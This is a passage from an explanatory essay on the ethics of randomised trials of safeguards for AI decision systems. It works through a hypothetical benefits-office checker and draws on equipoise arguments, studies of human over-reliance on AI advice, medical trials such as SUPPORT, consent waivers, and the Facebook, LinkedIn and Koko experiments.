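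The three-stage framework could help with this, even though there is little evidence that it makes people safer. A board that has followed the checker since its tests on closed files will already know most of the facts when the office asks for a live trial. It could then review only what is new, mainly how caseworkers will react. If nobody on the board can judge the software, the board can bring in a specialist, as Zurich's rules allow its committee to do.

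## Whether a control group may go without the safeguard

The benefits office already has the checker when its trial begins, but deliberately doesn't use it on 500 applicants' denials. On the figures used so far, 50 of those applicants wrongly lose their benefit. An ethics board will ask how the office can justify that.

Medical researchers usually answer this question with equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which option is better for the people affected. If nobody knows whether the checker helps, the control group isn't being denied a known benefit. It is less obvious who has to be uncertain, and about what.

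### Whose uncertainty counts

A doctor owes each patient the best available treatment, so it seems wrong for a doctor who thinks one treatment is better to assign patients at random. On a strict view, a trial is ethical only while the investigator has no preference at all. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called this condition "theoretical equipoise" and pointed out that hardly any trial could meet it. Researchers propose trials because a new treatment looks promising, and even a hunch that it is better would violate the condition.

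Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the preferred treatment. An investigator can strongly prefer one treatment, and even want it for a relative, while accepting that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman added that the trial, if successful, must be likely to settle the disagreement.

By this standard, a benefits director who is sure that the checker works can still run the trial if other informed people have good reasons for doubt. A director's doubts alone don't justify withholding a safeguard that everyone who knows the evidence considers effective. The requirement that the trial be able to settle the disagreement is harder to meet, since a trial with 500 denials in each group could confirm a large benefit but could not rule out a modest rise in wrong denials.

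Freedman's reasoning starts from a doctor's duty to patients, which a social scientist does not owe a benefits applicant. The philosopher Douglas MacKay argued in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018) that the government has a comparable duty. It owes residents certain outcomes, such as adequate housing, so it owes them the best proven policy for achieving each one, as long as the policy respects their rights and the government could sustain it with a just budget. MacKay's principle of policy equipoise therefore requires that, for every group in a government trial, experts either know that the group's treatment is better than the best proven policy or are reasonably uncertain which of the two is better.

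A trial can be unethical even when nobody knows which group will do better. An office might not know which of two cheap checkers is more accurate, but it would still be wrong to test one against the other if it could afford a method known to be more accurate than both.

MacKay's main example is Homebase, a New York City programme that helped families at risk of homelessness with rent arrears and legal problems. In 2010 the city randomly offered the service to 208 households and refused it to 207. Critics said the city already knew the service worked. More than 90% of the families it had helped did not enter a shelter within a year, but many of them might have kept their homes anyway. Better evidence came from comparing districts with and without the programme, but the city had not chosen those districts at random. Homebase also turned away about 1,500 households a year for lack of money,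 so the trial did not reduce the number of families who got help. MacKay gave no final verdict on the trial, because that depended on whether experts could still reasonably doubt that the service worked and whether a just city budget would have paid for everyone. The critics turned out to be right that it worked, although the earlier evidence had not established this. The evaluation found that 8% of the households offered the service spent a night in a shelter, compared with 14.5% of the control group.

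A benefits office rarely sets its own budget. MacKay (2023), in *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*, therefore judges an agency by the most effective policy it has the authority and resources to sustain. Real scarcity can also justify a lottery for a safeguard that everyone believes works. If the office's only spare reviewer can read 100 files a month, about half of those flagged, the remaining applicants will go without a second review whether or not there is a trial. But a lottery is fair only among people with equally strong claims, so households with no savings should come first if the office can identify them.

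### The argument against a control group

Someone who thinks the office should give everybody the checker could argue as follows:

1. The office exposes applicants to a known hazard, because it knows that its AI system recommends wrong denials.
2. The checker can be expected to reduce that hazard.
3. An organisation that exposes people to a known hazard must not withhold a protection that it has and can expect to work.

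It follows that the office must not leave a control group without the checker.

For some safeguards this is correct. Suppose the office discovered that its AI system was treating weekly wages as daily wages, and a programmer had a correction that gave the right figure in every closed file. Informed people would have no reason to disagree about whether the correction works, and withholding it from 500 applicants would be indefensible. The checker is a harder case because its effect depends on how caseworkers and reviewers respond to it.

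### Evidence that safeguards fail or backfire

The most common safeguard is a person who reviews what the AI recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates for an interview, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI system. People who had no AI advice, or advice with no racial preference, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were invented, and some of the simulated systems were more biased than any employer is likely to tolerate, so 90% is probably near the upper limit. But people also closely followed the moderately biased systems, whose bias was based on tests of real language models.

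Professionals may not do much better. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some decided alone, while others had advice from an AI system that ignored applicants' gender and nationality or from one that used both. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them what each did. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's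 interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer in a benefits office that wants to save money could face the same conflict.

In medicine, wrong advice can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the results measure how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor, not how often this happens in a clinic.

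An alert can also miss most of what it is supposed to find. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside evaluation in which a widely used sepsis alert missed 67% of patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all hospitalized patients.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that explanations don't consistently stop people from accepting wrong advice and sometimes make them trust it more, so having the benefits office's checker give a reason for each flag may not solve the problem. People also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of a condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

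*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports that, in an invented diagnostic task, warnings made people less likely to take on an AI system's bias. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) found that emergency specialists improved greatly on subtle cases of collapsed lung with AI as a second reader.

With evidence this mixed, informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the checker would reduce wrong denials overall. Excellent results on closed files would not settle the question, because those tests measure only how well the checker works under ideal conditions. 3ie, which promotes the evaluation of development programmes, calls this efficacy and distinguishes it from effectiveness in ordinary use. An office would have a much weaker case for a control group if several similar offices had already measured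 a large drop in wrong denials when caseworkers used the checker in their ordinary work.

Counting errors may also miss part of a safeguard's value. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people chose between hiring processes. They valued the chance to appeal or opt out and a bias audit about as much when the AI seldom made mistakes as when it often did. They valued having a human make the final decision more than any of these. A trial that took away applicants' right to appeal could therefore wrong them even if the number of errors stayed the same. The checker trial leaves appeals and the caseworker's decision in place for everybody, so this objection to it is weak.

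### Compared with what?

The claim that the office exposes people to a hazard also needs examining, because it depends on what would happen to them otherwise.

If the trial is compared with the present AI system, it does the control group no new harm. The group's 500 denials go out as they would have without the trial, with the same 50 mistakes. If caseworkers become less careful, the 35 households that newly lose money are all in the checked group, so this comparison gives more reason to worry about that group than about the control group.

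But this comparison is too generous to an office that was wrong to buy the AI system. Suppose that caseworkers working alone wrongly denied 70 of the same applicants each month, and the AI system raised this to 100. A checker that reduced it to 85 would look like a success in a trial with two groups, although applicants would still be worse off than under the older human process. To detect this, the office would need a third group, handled in the old way. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues had such a group, as did the one by Wilson and colleagues, where people were fairer without any AI than with a biased one. The old process can also be worse. If it produced 130 wrong denials a month, the AI system has already removed 30, and the office did not create the remaining hazard by buying it.

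Switching the AI off today might not restore the older process. If the office has since let a third of its caseworkers go, 300 applicants might have to wait an extra month for a decision. Wrong denials would fall from 100 to 70 if the remaining caseworkers were as careful as before, but those 300 households would wait longer for food money. Many of them would be eligible, so having no AI at all also carries a serious risk.

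These comparisons don't settle what the office owes its applicants. MacKay distinguishes a descriptive baseline, where harm means being worse off than one would otherwise be, from a normative baseline, where it means being worse off than one ought to be. He prefers the normative one, partly because a corrupt official who loses his job after an experiment exposes him has no right to complain of harm. An eligible household ought to receive its benefit, so by this standard a wrong denial is a harm in either group, whatever the old process would have done. The trial didn't cause the control group's 50 wrong denials, but the office should still correct them once it finds them.

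MacKay's test also suggests a better control group. If the office can afford a second reviewer for the checked group, it can probably afford one for the other group too. Let the reviewer reread 100 of the control group's 500 denials, chosen at random. About 10 will be wrong, and if the reviewer spots them all, the group's total falls from 50 to

50 − 10 = 40.

If caseworkers stay alert, the checked group still has only 20, and chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred trials. Both groups then have a second reviewer. The drawback is that the trial no longer compares the checker with the present procedure, because caseworkers in both groups know that somebody may reread their files. It measures whether the checker chooses files better than a lottery, which is what an office with a spare reviewer most needs to know.

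### Doctors' hours: FIRST and iCOMPARE

In two American trials, researchers relaxed a safeguard that was already in force, which goes further than withholding a new one. In 2011 the council that accredits American medical training limited first-year doctors across the country to 16-hour shifts, without a randomised trial. Tired doctors make mistakes, so shorter shifts seemed certain to help patients, but they also mean more handovers between doctors, and information can get lost each time.

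FIRST randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes in 2014, and iCOMPARE assigned 63 programmes in internal medicine in 2015. Half kept the existing rules on trainees' hours. The other half could ignore the maximum shift length and the minimum rest between shifts, but trainees in both groups still had to average no more than 80 hours a week.

Bilimoria and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in FIRST, 9.1% of patients in the flexible programmes died or suffered a serious complication within 30 days of surgery, compared with 9.0% in the standard ones. Trainees on flexible hours were less likely to have left in the middle of an operation, but more likely to say that their hours damaged their family life. For iCOMPARE, Silber and colleagues reported in 2019 that 30-day mortality had fallen from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers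 had decided in advance to accept flexible hours if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point. They ruled out a disadvantage above 0.93 points, so flexible hours met the test, but the trial did not rule out about nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

The consumer group Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association complained to federal officials in 2015 that both trials were unethical. They argued that researchers were exposing trainees to the known dangers of exhaustion, including car crashes, needle injuries and depression, and had not asked trainees or patients for consent. Defenders replied that first-year doctors had worked such shifts until 2011, that more senior trainees still did, and that nobody had shown that the 16-hour limit made patients safer.

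The defenders were right about patients, since experts did disagree about whether fatigue or handovers did more damage, but their case was weaker for the trainees. A study published in 2005 had already found that first-year doctors were more than twice as likely to crash their cars after an extended shift as after a shorter one. Uncertainty about what is best for patients doesn't justify exposing trainees to a known risk. A board reviewing the checker should likewise ask about particular groups of applicants. If the checker is known to miss errors in files from people who speak little English, there may be no equipoise for them, even if its overall effect is uncertain.

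In 2017 the council let first-year doctors work 24-hour shifts again, with up to four more hours for handing over patients. The trials had given it at least some evidence for this change, whereas it had lacked evidence for the limit when it introduced it.

### The SUPPORT oxygen trial

Very premature babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can damage their eyes, and too little can injure the brain or kill them. In the 2000s, American doctors commonly aimed to keep a baby's blood oxygen saturation between 85% and 95%. Between 2005 and 2009, the SUPPORT trial randomly assigned 1,316 babies to the lower part of that range (85–89%) or the upper part (91–95%).

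Fewer survivors in the lower-range group had severe eye disease (8.6%, compared with 17.9% in the upper-range group), but more babies in the lower-range group died before leaving hospital (19.9%, compared with 16.2%). A later analysis of five similar trials, with nearly 5,000 babies in total, also found more deaths at the lower range.

In March 2013 OHRP told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which led the trial, that its consent forms had not properly warned parents of foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health and many bioethicists defended the researchers. They said that both ranges were within accepted care and that experts had not known which was better. Babies in both groups had also survived more often than babies outside the trial. OHRP suspended its action against the university that June but did not withdraw its criticism.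 Federal courts later dismissed a lawsuit by several families because the families could not prove the trial had injured their children.

The comparison with babies outside the trial is weak evidence, since those babies may already have been sicker. The critics also had a good point that care in the trial differed from ordinary care. An ordinary doctor could aim anywhere in the accepted range and adjust the target for a particular baby. The trial kept each baby in a narrower band, and its monitors gave altered readings so that staff would not know which one. SUPPORT had no group that received ordinary care, so it could not show whether babies in either group did worse than they would have under ordinary care.

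Equipoise gave the researchers a good reason to run the trial, because doctors were already choosing between these oxygen levels without knowing which was safer. But the researchers could be unsure which group would do better without expecting both to do equally well, and parents could reasonably want to know that the assignment might affect their child. SUPPORT also gives the benefits office a reason to keep one group on the present procedure. If every applicant in the trial got some new form of checking, the office could not tell whether the trial itself had made people worse off.

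### Why people object to experiments

Some people would probably dislike the office's trial even if equipoise clearly held. In 2019 Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies in which 5,873 participants judged invented decisions in areas such as healthcare and poverty relief. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent catheter infections, the kind the Keystone project tackled. The director could print the safety steps on doctors' badges, put them on posters, or assign patients at random to one method or the other to see which works better. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than introducing either method for everybody.

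This looks irrational, since participants would accept everything the experiment does to patients as a general policy. Michelle Meyer had argued a year earlier, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, 2018), that random assignment is normally unfair only if there is good evidence beforehand that one group will do significantly better than another, or than people outside the trial.

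Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found a less troubling explanation. In their studies of experiments by companies, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. Average ratings can hide this. Suppose one person rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, and another rates badges 2 and posters 5. Each method averages 3.5, but if both people rate the experiment by the method they like less, it averages 2. They then appear to object to experimenting, when each objects to one of the methods.

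Meyer's group answered in 2020 with five studies in which the same 1,955 people rated both policies and the experiment. Many disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies, so Mislavsky and colleagues' explanation can't cover every case, though it probably covers some. Where people do judge a trial by its worst condition, a control group with a second reviewer for 100 random files should attract fewer complaints than one with no second review. Some people will object anyway, and the office shouldn't treat their discomfort as proof that the trial is unfair.

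### Three devices out of 1,357

Organisations can often avoid this kind of objection by introducing a product without a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence on all 1,357 medical devices using AI that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and linked 34 of them to a registered trial. Most of those trials measured something like diagnostic accuracy. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

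The true number is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that a summary did not mention, and they did not count manufacturers' unpublished studies. Also, not every device needs a trial of survival. More than three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and a tool that only sharpens an image may not need one. Still, an earlier count also found few trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices and found a randomised trial reported for six.

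The lack of evidence probably has more to do with regulation and financial incentives than with public dislike of experiments. Most AI devices reach the American market because the manufacturer persuades the FDA that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which generally doesn't require a new trial on patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers often pay for authorised devices without evidence of better outcomes, and that investors reward companies for quick authorisation. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that, among 903 devices, those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled, although this may be because weaker products come with less information.

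A hospital that buys one of these devices for all its patients has no control group, so nobody can accuse it of withholding the device, but it also has no good way to find out whether the device is harming patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues want manufacturers to run trials with at least 2,000 patients once a device is on the market. A trial of that size would reveal a large effect, but a modest rise in harm could go unnoticed, as it could in the benefits office.

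## Consent, notice and the right to refuse

Even with good reason to run its trial, the benefits office must decide what to tell the 1,000 applicants in it and whether any of them can refuse to take part. Organisers sometimes describe weaker arrangements as consent, so it helps to distinguish the two.

| | What the office does | Can an applicant stay out? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Explains the trial and its risks, and includes only people who agree | Yes | The results leave out people who don't reply |
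| Opt-out | Explains the trial and includes everyone who doesn't object | Yes | Silence counts as agreement |
| Individual notice | Writes to each applicant about the trial | No | The applicant can only complain or appeal |
| Public notice | Announces the trial on a website or an office wall | No | Most applicants will never see it |
| Representation | Lets some applicants or advocates speak for the rest | No | Nobody has asked the applicant |

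The EU's rules for testing high-risk AI require informed consent in most cases, while the White House memorandum provides for an opt-out only "when possible".

### When a board can waive consent

If the university sends the trial to its review board, the board starts from the requirement of informed consent. Under section 46.116 of the Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers must describe the foreseeable risks and tell people that they will not lose any benefit to which they are otherwise entitled if they refuse.

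A board can waive all of this under a general waiver if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- they could not practicably do it without identifiable information, if they use any;
- the waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare;
- the researchers will give people relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

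A separate waiver covers much the same kinds of study as the federal exemption for public benefit programmes, but applies when state or local officials conduct or approve the research. The board must then find only that the research would not be practicable without the waiver. For this waiver, the regulation sets no limit on risk and doesn't require researchers to tell anyone afterwards.

The checker trial would struggle to qualify for the general waiver. If caseworkers become less careful, an applicant in the checked group has an 11% chance of a wrong denial instead of 10%. Minimal risk means no more risk than people meet in daily life, so the university could argue that one more percentage point is trivial for applicants who already run a 10% risk. But that argument would let an office with worse ordinary service describe a more dangerous trial as minimal risk. The one-point increase is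 also a net figure, which subtracts the 30 households that the second reviewer rescues from the 35 that newly lose their food money.

Under the state and local waiver, the board could drop the consent requirement without settling any of this. It would still have to decide whether the risks were reasonable, which gives applicants more protection than the federal exemption does. But it is odd that people applying for help buying food would have less protection than job applicants. If the university used a federal grant to test a similar checker on job applications at a private firm, the board could waive the applicants' consent only if the risk was minimal.

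### What refusals do to the results

The remaining condition is that the trial would be impracticable with consent. Cost is a weak argument, because the office could add a question to a form that applicants already fill in. HHS (1982) cited the large number of participants when it wanted to exempt benefit projects from board review, but writing to 1,000 people is feasible. The better argument is about which applicants would fail to answer.

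Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants have recently moved, are ill or read little English. They find it hard to produce documents, so 52 of their denials are wrong, compared with 48 among the other 800. If the office asks for consent by post and none of the 200 replies, the trial loses a fifth of its cases and more than half of its wrong denials. The office can still make a fair comparison by dividing the other 800 at random, but the results will only show how the checker works for people who answer letters.

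Seeking consent only from applicants already assigned to the checker would be much worse. If the 100 hard-to-reach people in that group dropped out and the checker had no effect, the group would have 24 wrong denials among 400 people (6%), while the control group would still have 50 among 500 (10%). The checker would appear to prevent 40% of wrong denials.

Finland made participation in its basic income experiment compulsory to avoid selection bias. An opt-out is less coercive and would also limit the bias, since most people probably won't object. But it keeps hard-to-reach applicants in the trial by treating an unopened letter as permission. Officials in Michigan and Australia also drew conclusions from people's silence, and they wrongly accused benefit claimants of fraud in Michigan and billed them for debts they didn't owe in Australia.

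Opting out of the checker could also leave an applicant worse off, if the file goes to a caseworker who has come to rely on the checker and doesn't know about the refusal. When caseworkers who have become less careful work without the checker, 170 of every 1,000 denials are wrong, a higher rate than in either group of the trial. To offer a real right to refuse, the office would have to keep some caseworkers away from the checker and send them the files of everyone who opted out.

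### Does a government need consent to experiment?

In 2017 the Canadian province of Ontario was running a basic income pilot that guaranteed a single person at least C$16,989 a year. It enrolled only people who had agreed to take part. If the province had introduced the same policy by law, it would not have asked each of them. MacKay and Chakrabarti (2019), in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, ask why a pilot should need more permission than a law. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

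1. The basic purpose of consent is to protect autonomy, meaning each person's right to govern their own life.
2. A legitimate government has the right to decide some matters, such as welfare policy, and individual residents have no veto over those decisions.
3. A government that tries out a policy on such a matter therefore doesn't infringe anyone's autonomy.

On one view, a government experiment doesn't need consent if the institution running or authorising it has authority over the matter and collecting the data doesn't infringe participants' autonomy. As a rule of thumb, an agency without the authority to adopt a policy probably can't test it on people unless a body with that authority authorises the test.

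MacKay and Chakrabarti add that regulations should allow trials without consent only when asking for it is impracticable. They don't think this condition is strictly necessary for a trial to be ethical, but officials sometimes neglect their other duties, and consent gives people some extra protection when that happens. They would also allow research that does infringe autonomy if consent is impracticable, the infringement is minor, and the knowledge is valuable enough to outweigh it.

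The checker trial does fairly well by this account. The office can decide which denials a second reviewer reads, and it already holds the files. If the university also wanted to interview households the office had refused about what they had eaten that week, it would need their consent. The Robodebt pilot would have failed the first condition, because the department had no legal authority to raise debts from averaged income, even in a trial.

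One of MacKay and Chakrabarti's examples also involves food assistance. From late 2011 to the end of 2012, the Healthy Incentives Pilot gave 7,500 randomly chosen SNAP households in Massachusetts 30 cents back for every dollar of benefits they spent on certain fruits and vegetables. Another 47,596 eligible households got nothing extra, and officials asked neither group for consent. Congress had authorised such pilots, and the government could already see what people bought with their benefit cards. Asking for consent would also have changed what the pilot was testing, because the government would introduce a permanent incentive by announcing it, without asking for consent.

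That reasoning is persuasive for a pilot that could only give people money, but the checker can cause an eligible household to lose it. The office's authority over its procedures doesn't include a right to refuse people what the law entitles them to, so even if it doesn't have to ask permission for the test, it is still responsible for the harm. MacKay and Chakrabarti would probably agree, since they require a trial without consent to satisfy policy equipoise and beneficence as well.

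A common defence of such trials is that applicants never consented to the ordinary process either. Nobody asked them before the office bought its AI system, and the control group gets the same treatment everyone got before the trial. This is a good reply to someone who wants every applicant to have a veto over the trial but not over the service itself, but it doesn't justify keeping the trial secret. People who dislike an ordinary procedure can find out what it is, complain to a newspaper and vote for someone who promises to change it. They can't do any of this about a trial they have never heard of. MacKay and Chakrabarti suggest publishing the important facts about an experiment when its organisers don't ask for consent.

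Others doubt that asking for consent would achieve much, because applicants who need the money can't freely refuse. The office can promise that refusal won't affect the claim, but a parent who can't afford food may not want to take the chance. It would help if someone outside the office asked for consent and kept the answers from the caseworkers. Still, if people consent because they need the money, their consent does little to justify putting them at risk. A board should approve the trial only if the risk to applicants would be acceptable even without their consent.

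### Asking the caseworkers

Caseworkers are in a different position from applicants. Their employer can tell them to use a new tool, much as it can change their hours or forms. But the trial records their mistakes, and they may reasonably fear that a manager will use the results to decide whom to dismiss.

In Project STAR, which began in 1985, Tennessee randomly assigned teachers and pupils in 79 schools to small classes, ordinary classes or ordinary classes with an aide. School systems volunteered, but the organisers didn't ask most teachers or parents for consent. MacKay and Chakrabarti think this was acceptable because the state legislature had authority over class sizes, the study collected the same kinds of information as schools already did, and individual consent might have required moving many teachers and pupils. Unlike STAR, which tested the effect of class size, the checker trial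 partly tests whether the staff stop paying attention.

The state and local waiver could also cover caseworkers, but the university would find it harder to argue that asking for their consent was impracticable. If there were 20 caseworkers, a researcher could explain the trial in one meeting and then speak to each of them without a manager in the room. Caseworkers could refuse interviews and surveys even if they had to use the checker.

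Telling caseworkers everything might distort the trial's results. If they know that researchers are counting the errors they let through, they will probably stay alert until the study ends. The office would see 20 wrong denials in the checked group against 50 in the control group and adopt the checker. A few months later the caseworkers might relax, and the monthly total of wrong denials would reach 110. The researchers could instead explain that they are measuring the accuracy of the whole process, and disclose their particular interest in alertness afterwards. The board would have to approve this omission.

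In return, the office should promise in writing that managers won't see individual results, which would be nearly useless to them anyway. If each of the 20 caseworkers issues 50 of the month's 1,000 denials, and all are equally careful, each will have five wrong denials on average. But one could easily have two and another eight by chance. A manager who dismissed the caseworker with eight would be punishing bad luck, and the rest of the staff would learn to hide mistakes from the next study.

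### Facebook, LinkedIn and Koko

Private companies can't appeal to a government's right to make policy, so they have often relied on their terms of service. The best-known dispute concerns Facebook's 2012 news-feed experiment. The software left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and negative words for others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out on a given viewing, though it remained on the friend's own page. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

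Facebook did not tell users that they were part of its emotional contagion experiment. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. But the journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that the study had no consent beyond the terms of service and no meaningful outside review.

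Facebook's best defence is that it has always shaped every user's news feed. Goel (2014) reported in the *New York Times* that the company routinely adjusted feeds to test things like the number of advertisements, often without users' knowledge. A routine change to the ranking could have affected people's moods just as much, and nobody would have asked for their consent. MacKay and Chakrabarti cite a similar argument that hospitals can reasonably compare two disinfectant soaps without asking patients. But patients share the hospital's goal of clean hands, whereas few Facebook users would want the company to test whether it could worsen their mood. The tiny average effect is also limited reassurance, because the researchers counted words and did not check whether anyone with depression got worse.

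LinkedIn's experiments had higher stakes because they concerned people's jobs. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly varied how many close and distant contacts its "People You May Know" feature recommended to more than 20 million members. It did not inform them, according to *LinkedIn ran social experiments on 20 million users over five years*, a *New York Times* report syndicated in Jordan News. Under LinkedIn's policy, outside researchers could not "experiment or perform tests on our members", but the policy did not explicitly tell members that LinkedIn itself might. The company said it had done the research "without any experimentation on members", although there were over four million "experimental subjects" in the published study's first round.

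An ethics board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) approved the study. In The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman questioned what the researchers had told the board. He also counted 46 pages of policies that a member would have to read to learn that LinkedIn could experiment on them. A member who read them all still could not have learned which experiment was under way.

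A stronger defence than the user agreement is that nobody could have been sure beforehand which members would do better, and all of them could ignore the recommendations. Earlier studies without random assignment had suggested that close contacts led to more jobs, but LinkedIn's experiments found that moderately distant ones helped more. Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and co-author, went too far when he said that no one "was put at a disadvantage". If distant contacts help people find work, members whom LinkedIn steered towards close ones probably missed some opportunities. Sinan Aral of MIT defended the experiments as a way to give everyone a better algorithm. By the time of the 2022 news report, LinkedIn had used the findings in other features but had not changed "People You May Know" because of the study.

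LinkedIn could easily have told members that it was testing different kinds of recommendation and offered them a button to decline. If a tenth of them had declined, 18 million people would have remained in the experiment.

Koko is a free service through which people in distress receive short messages from anonymous peers. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had helped write messages to about 4,000 people. Peer helpers could let the model draft a reply and then decide whether to send it. Recipients rated these messages higher than those written by people alone, and response times halved. Morris added that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, which led many readers to conclude that Koko had deceived its users. He later explained that he had been describing his own team's reaction, and that each message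 had carried a label saying Koko's bot had helped write it.

No ethics board reviewed the experiment. Morris said that it was a product feature and that a university would have treated a similar study as exempt. An exemption is doubtful, because the one for harmless behavioural experiments covers only adults who agree beforehand. His better argument is that a human chose to send every message, as usual, and that the label was accurate. If Morris's account is right, Koko's users knew far more than the users in the Facebook, LinkedIn and Zurich Reddit experiments. But users can't learn from a label that the company is comparing the message's effects with those of other messages, and by the time a distressed person reads the label, they have already asked for help.

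### What people want to know

Surveys suggest that people want much more than a label. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of about 2,000 American adults about decisions made by algorithms, 83% said they would want to know what information an algorithm had used about them, and 91% said they would want a way to correct it. Platt and colleagues published a survey the same year in which most Americans also wanted to know when AI was used in their healthcare.

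This evidence is only indirectly about trials. Almost anyone will tell a pollster that they want more information, since they give up nothing by saying so. The surveys also didn't ask food assistance applicants whether they would want a letter about a checker.

Researchers often don't tell people about a study unless they have to. In *Researcher Views and Practices around Informing, Getting Consent, and Sharing Research Outputs*, Proferes and Walker surveyed 52 researchers who used public Twitter posts. Only 6 of the 45 who answered the question had sought consent when their ethics board didn't require it, and 10 of 46 had informed users in some other way. Some worried that being contacted would make users anxious. The sample is small and dates from before 2020. Using someone's public post is also much less serious than changing how an office handles their claim.

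People may also not know about the trial even if the office sends them a letter. Households in the Healthy Incentives Pilot received several notices and a specially marked benefit card, yet four to six months after they joined, only 62% said they had heard of the pilot. If the office's letters did no better, about 13 of the 35 newly refused households would not know that they had been in a trial. People may pay more attention to a letter about losing money than to one about cheaper vegetables, so the office should repeat the notice in the denial letter. There it should tell people that it is testing a new check, that a person made the decision, and how to appeal. It should also include a telephone number, which was deliberately left out of the Robodebt letters.

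### Representatives of decision subjects

Individual notice comes too late for an applicant to change the trial's design, but people who have already been through the process could influence the design earlier. In a 1997 malaria trial in Pakistan, village elders agreed to let researchers spray homes with a new insecticide, but individual residents were not asked. MacKay and Chakrabarti doubt that the elders' agreement was enough, because people have strong rights over what happens inside their own homes. An elder may know what most villagers would accept, but can't waive a family's right to refuse.

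The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Anna Lenhart, June 2026) proposes a more organised form of representation. Lenhart models it on the FDA programme that recruits and trains patients to advise on medicines, including how companies design trials and what they measure. She wants the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to try involving decision subjects when it buys AI systems for consequential decisions. Under her proposal, NIST, the federal standards institute, would also involve them in writing standards, and Congress could add similar programmes to new laws.

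The memo warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show and gives them no real influence. The proposal focuses on federal purchasing and standards, so by itself it would not ensure that a former applicant took part when a county benefits office planned a trial.

The office could do that without waiting for Congress. A former applicant might point out that counting wrong denials misses the difference between a household that gets its money back in three days and one that waits two months. They could also say whether the office's letter made sense to someone who had never heard of a language model. The office should pay representatives for their time and choose some who have been wrongly refused, since people whose claims went smoothly may not know what an appeal is like.

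A few representatives can't tell the office how many applicants would object. The office could estimate this by describing the trial to 100 recent applicants who won't be in it and asking whether they would have accepted it. Social scientists call this inferred consent. If 90 said yes, the office would have good evidence that most applicants don't mind, but it should expect about 100 of the 1,000 people in the trial to object if asked. The representatives could use the survey results to argue for a smaller trial or an opt-out, but their objections would matter only if the office had to answer them in writing before the first case entered the trial.

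## Shadow mode: testing without affecting decisions

The benefits office could run its checker in shadow mode for a month, hiding the flags from caseworkers, before it exposes applicants to any risk. A shadow trial still uses people's files, but nobody can lose a benefit because the checker made caseworkers careless. This makes it much easier to justify without consent than a live trial. At Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, an ethics board waived consent for a silent trial in intensive care because nobody's treatment would change and the researchers lacked the resources to ask every patient.

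### How a shadow trial works

*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out the plan for that trial. The model used signals from bedside monitors to estimate how likely a patient was to deteriorate. The researchers planned to run it for six months in a 42-bed unit, with up to 1,200 patients.

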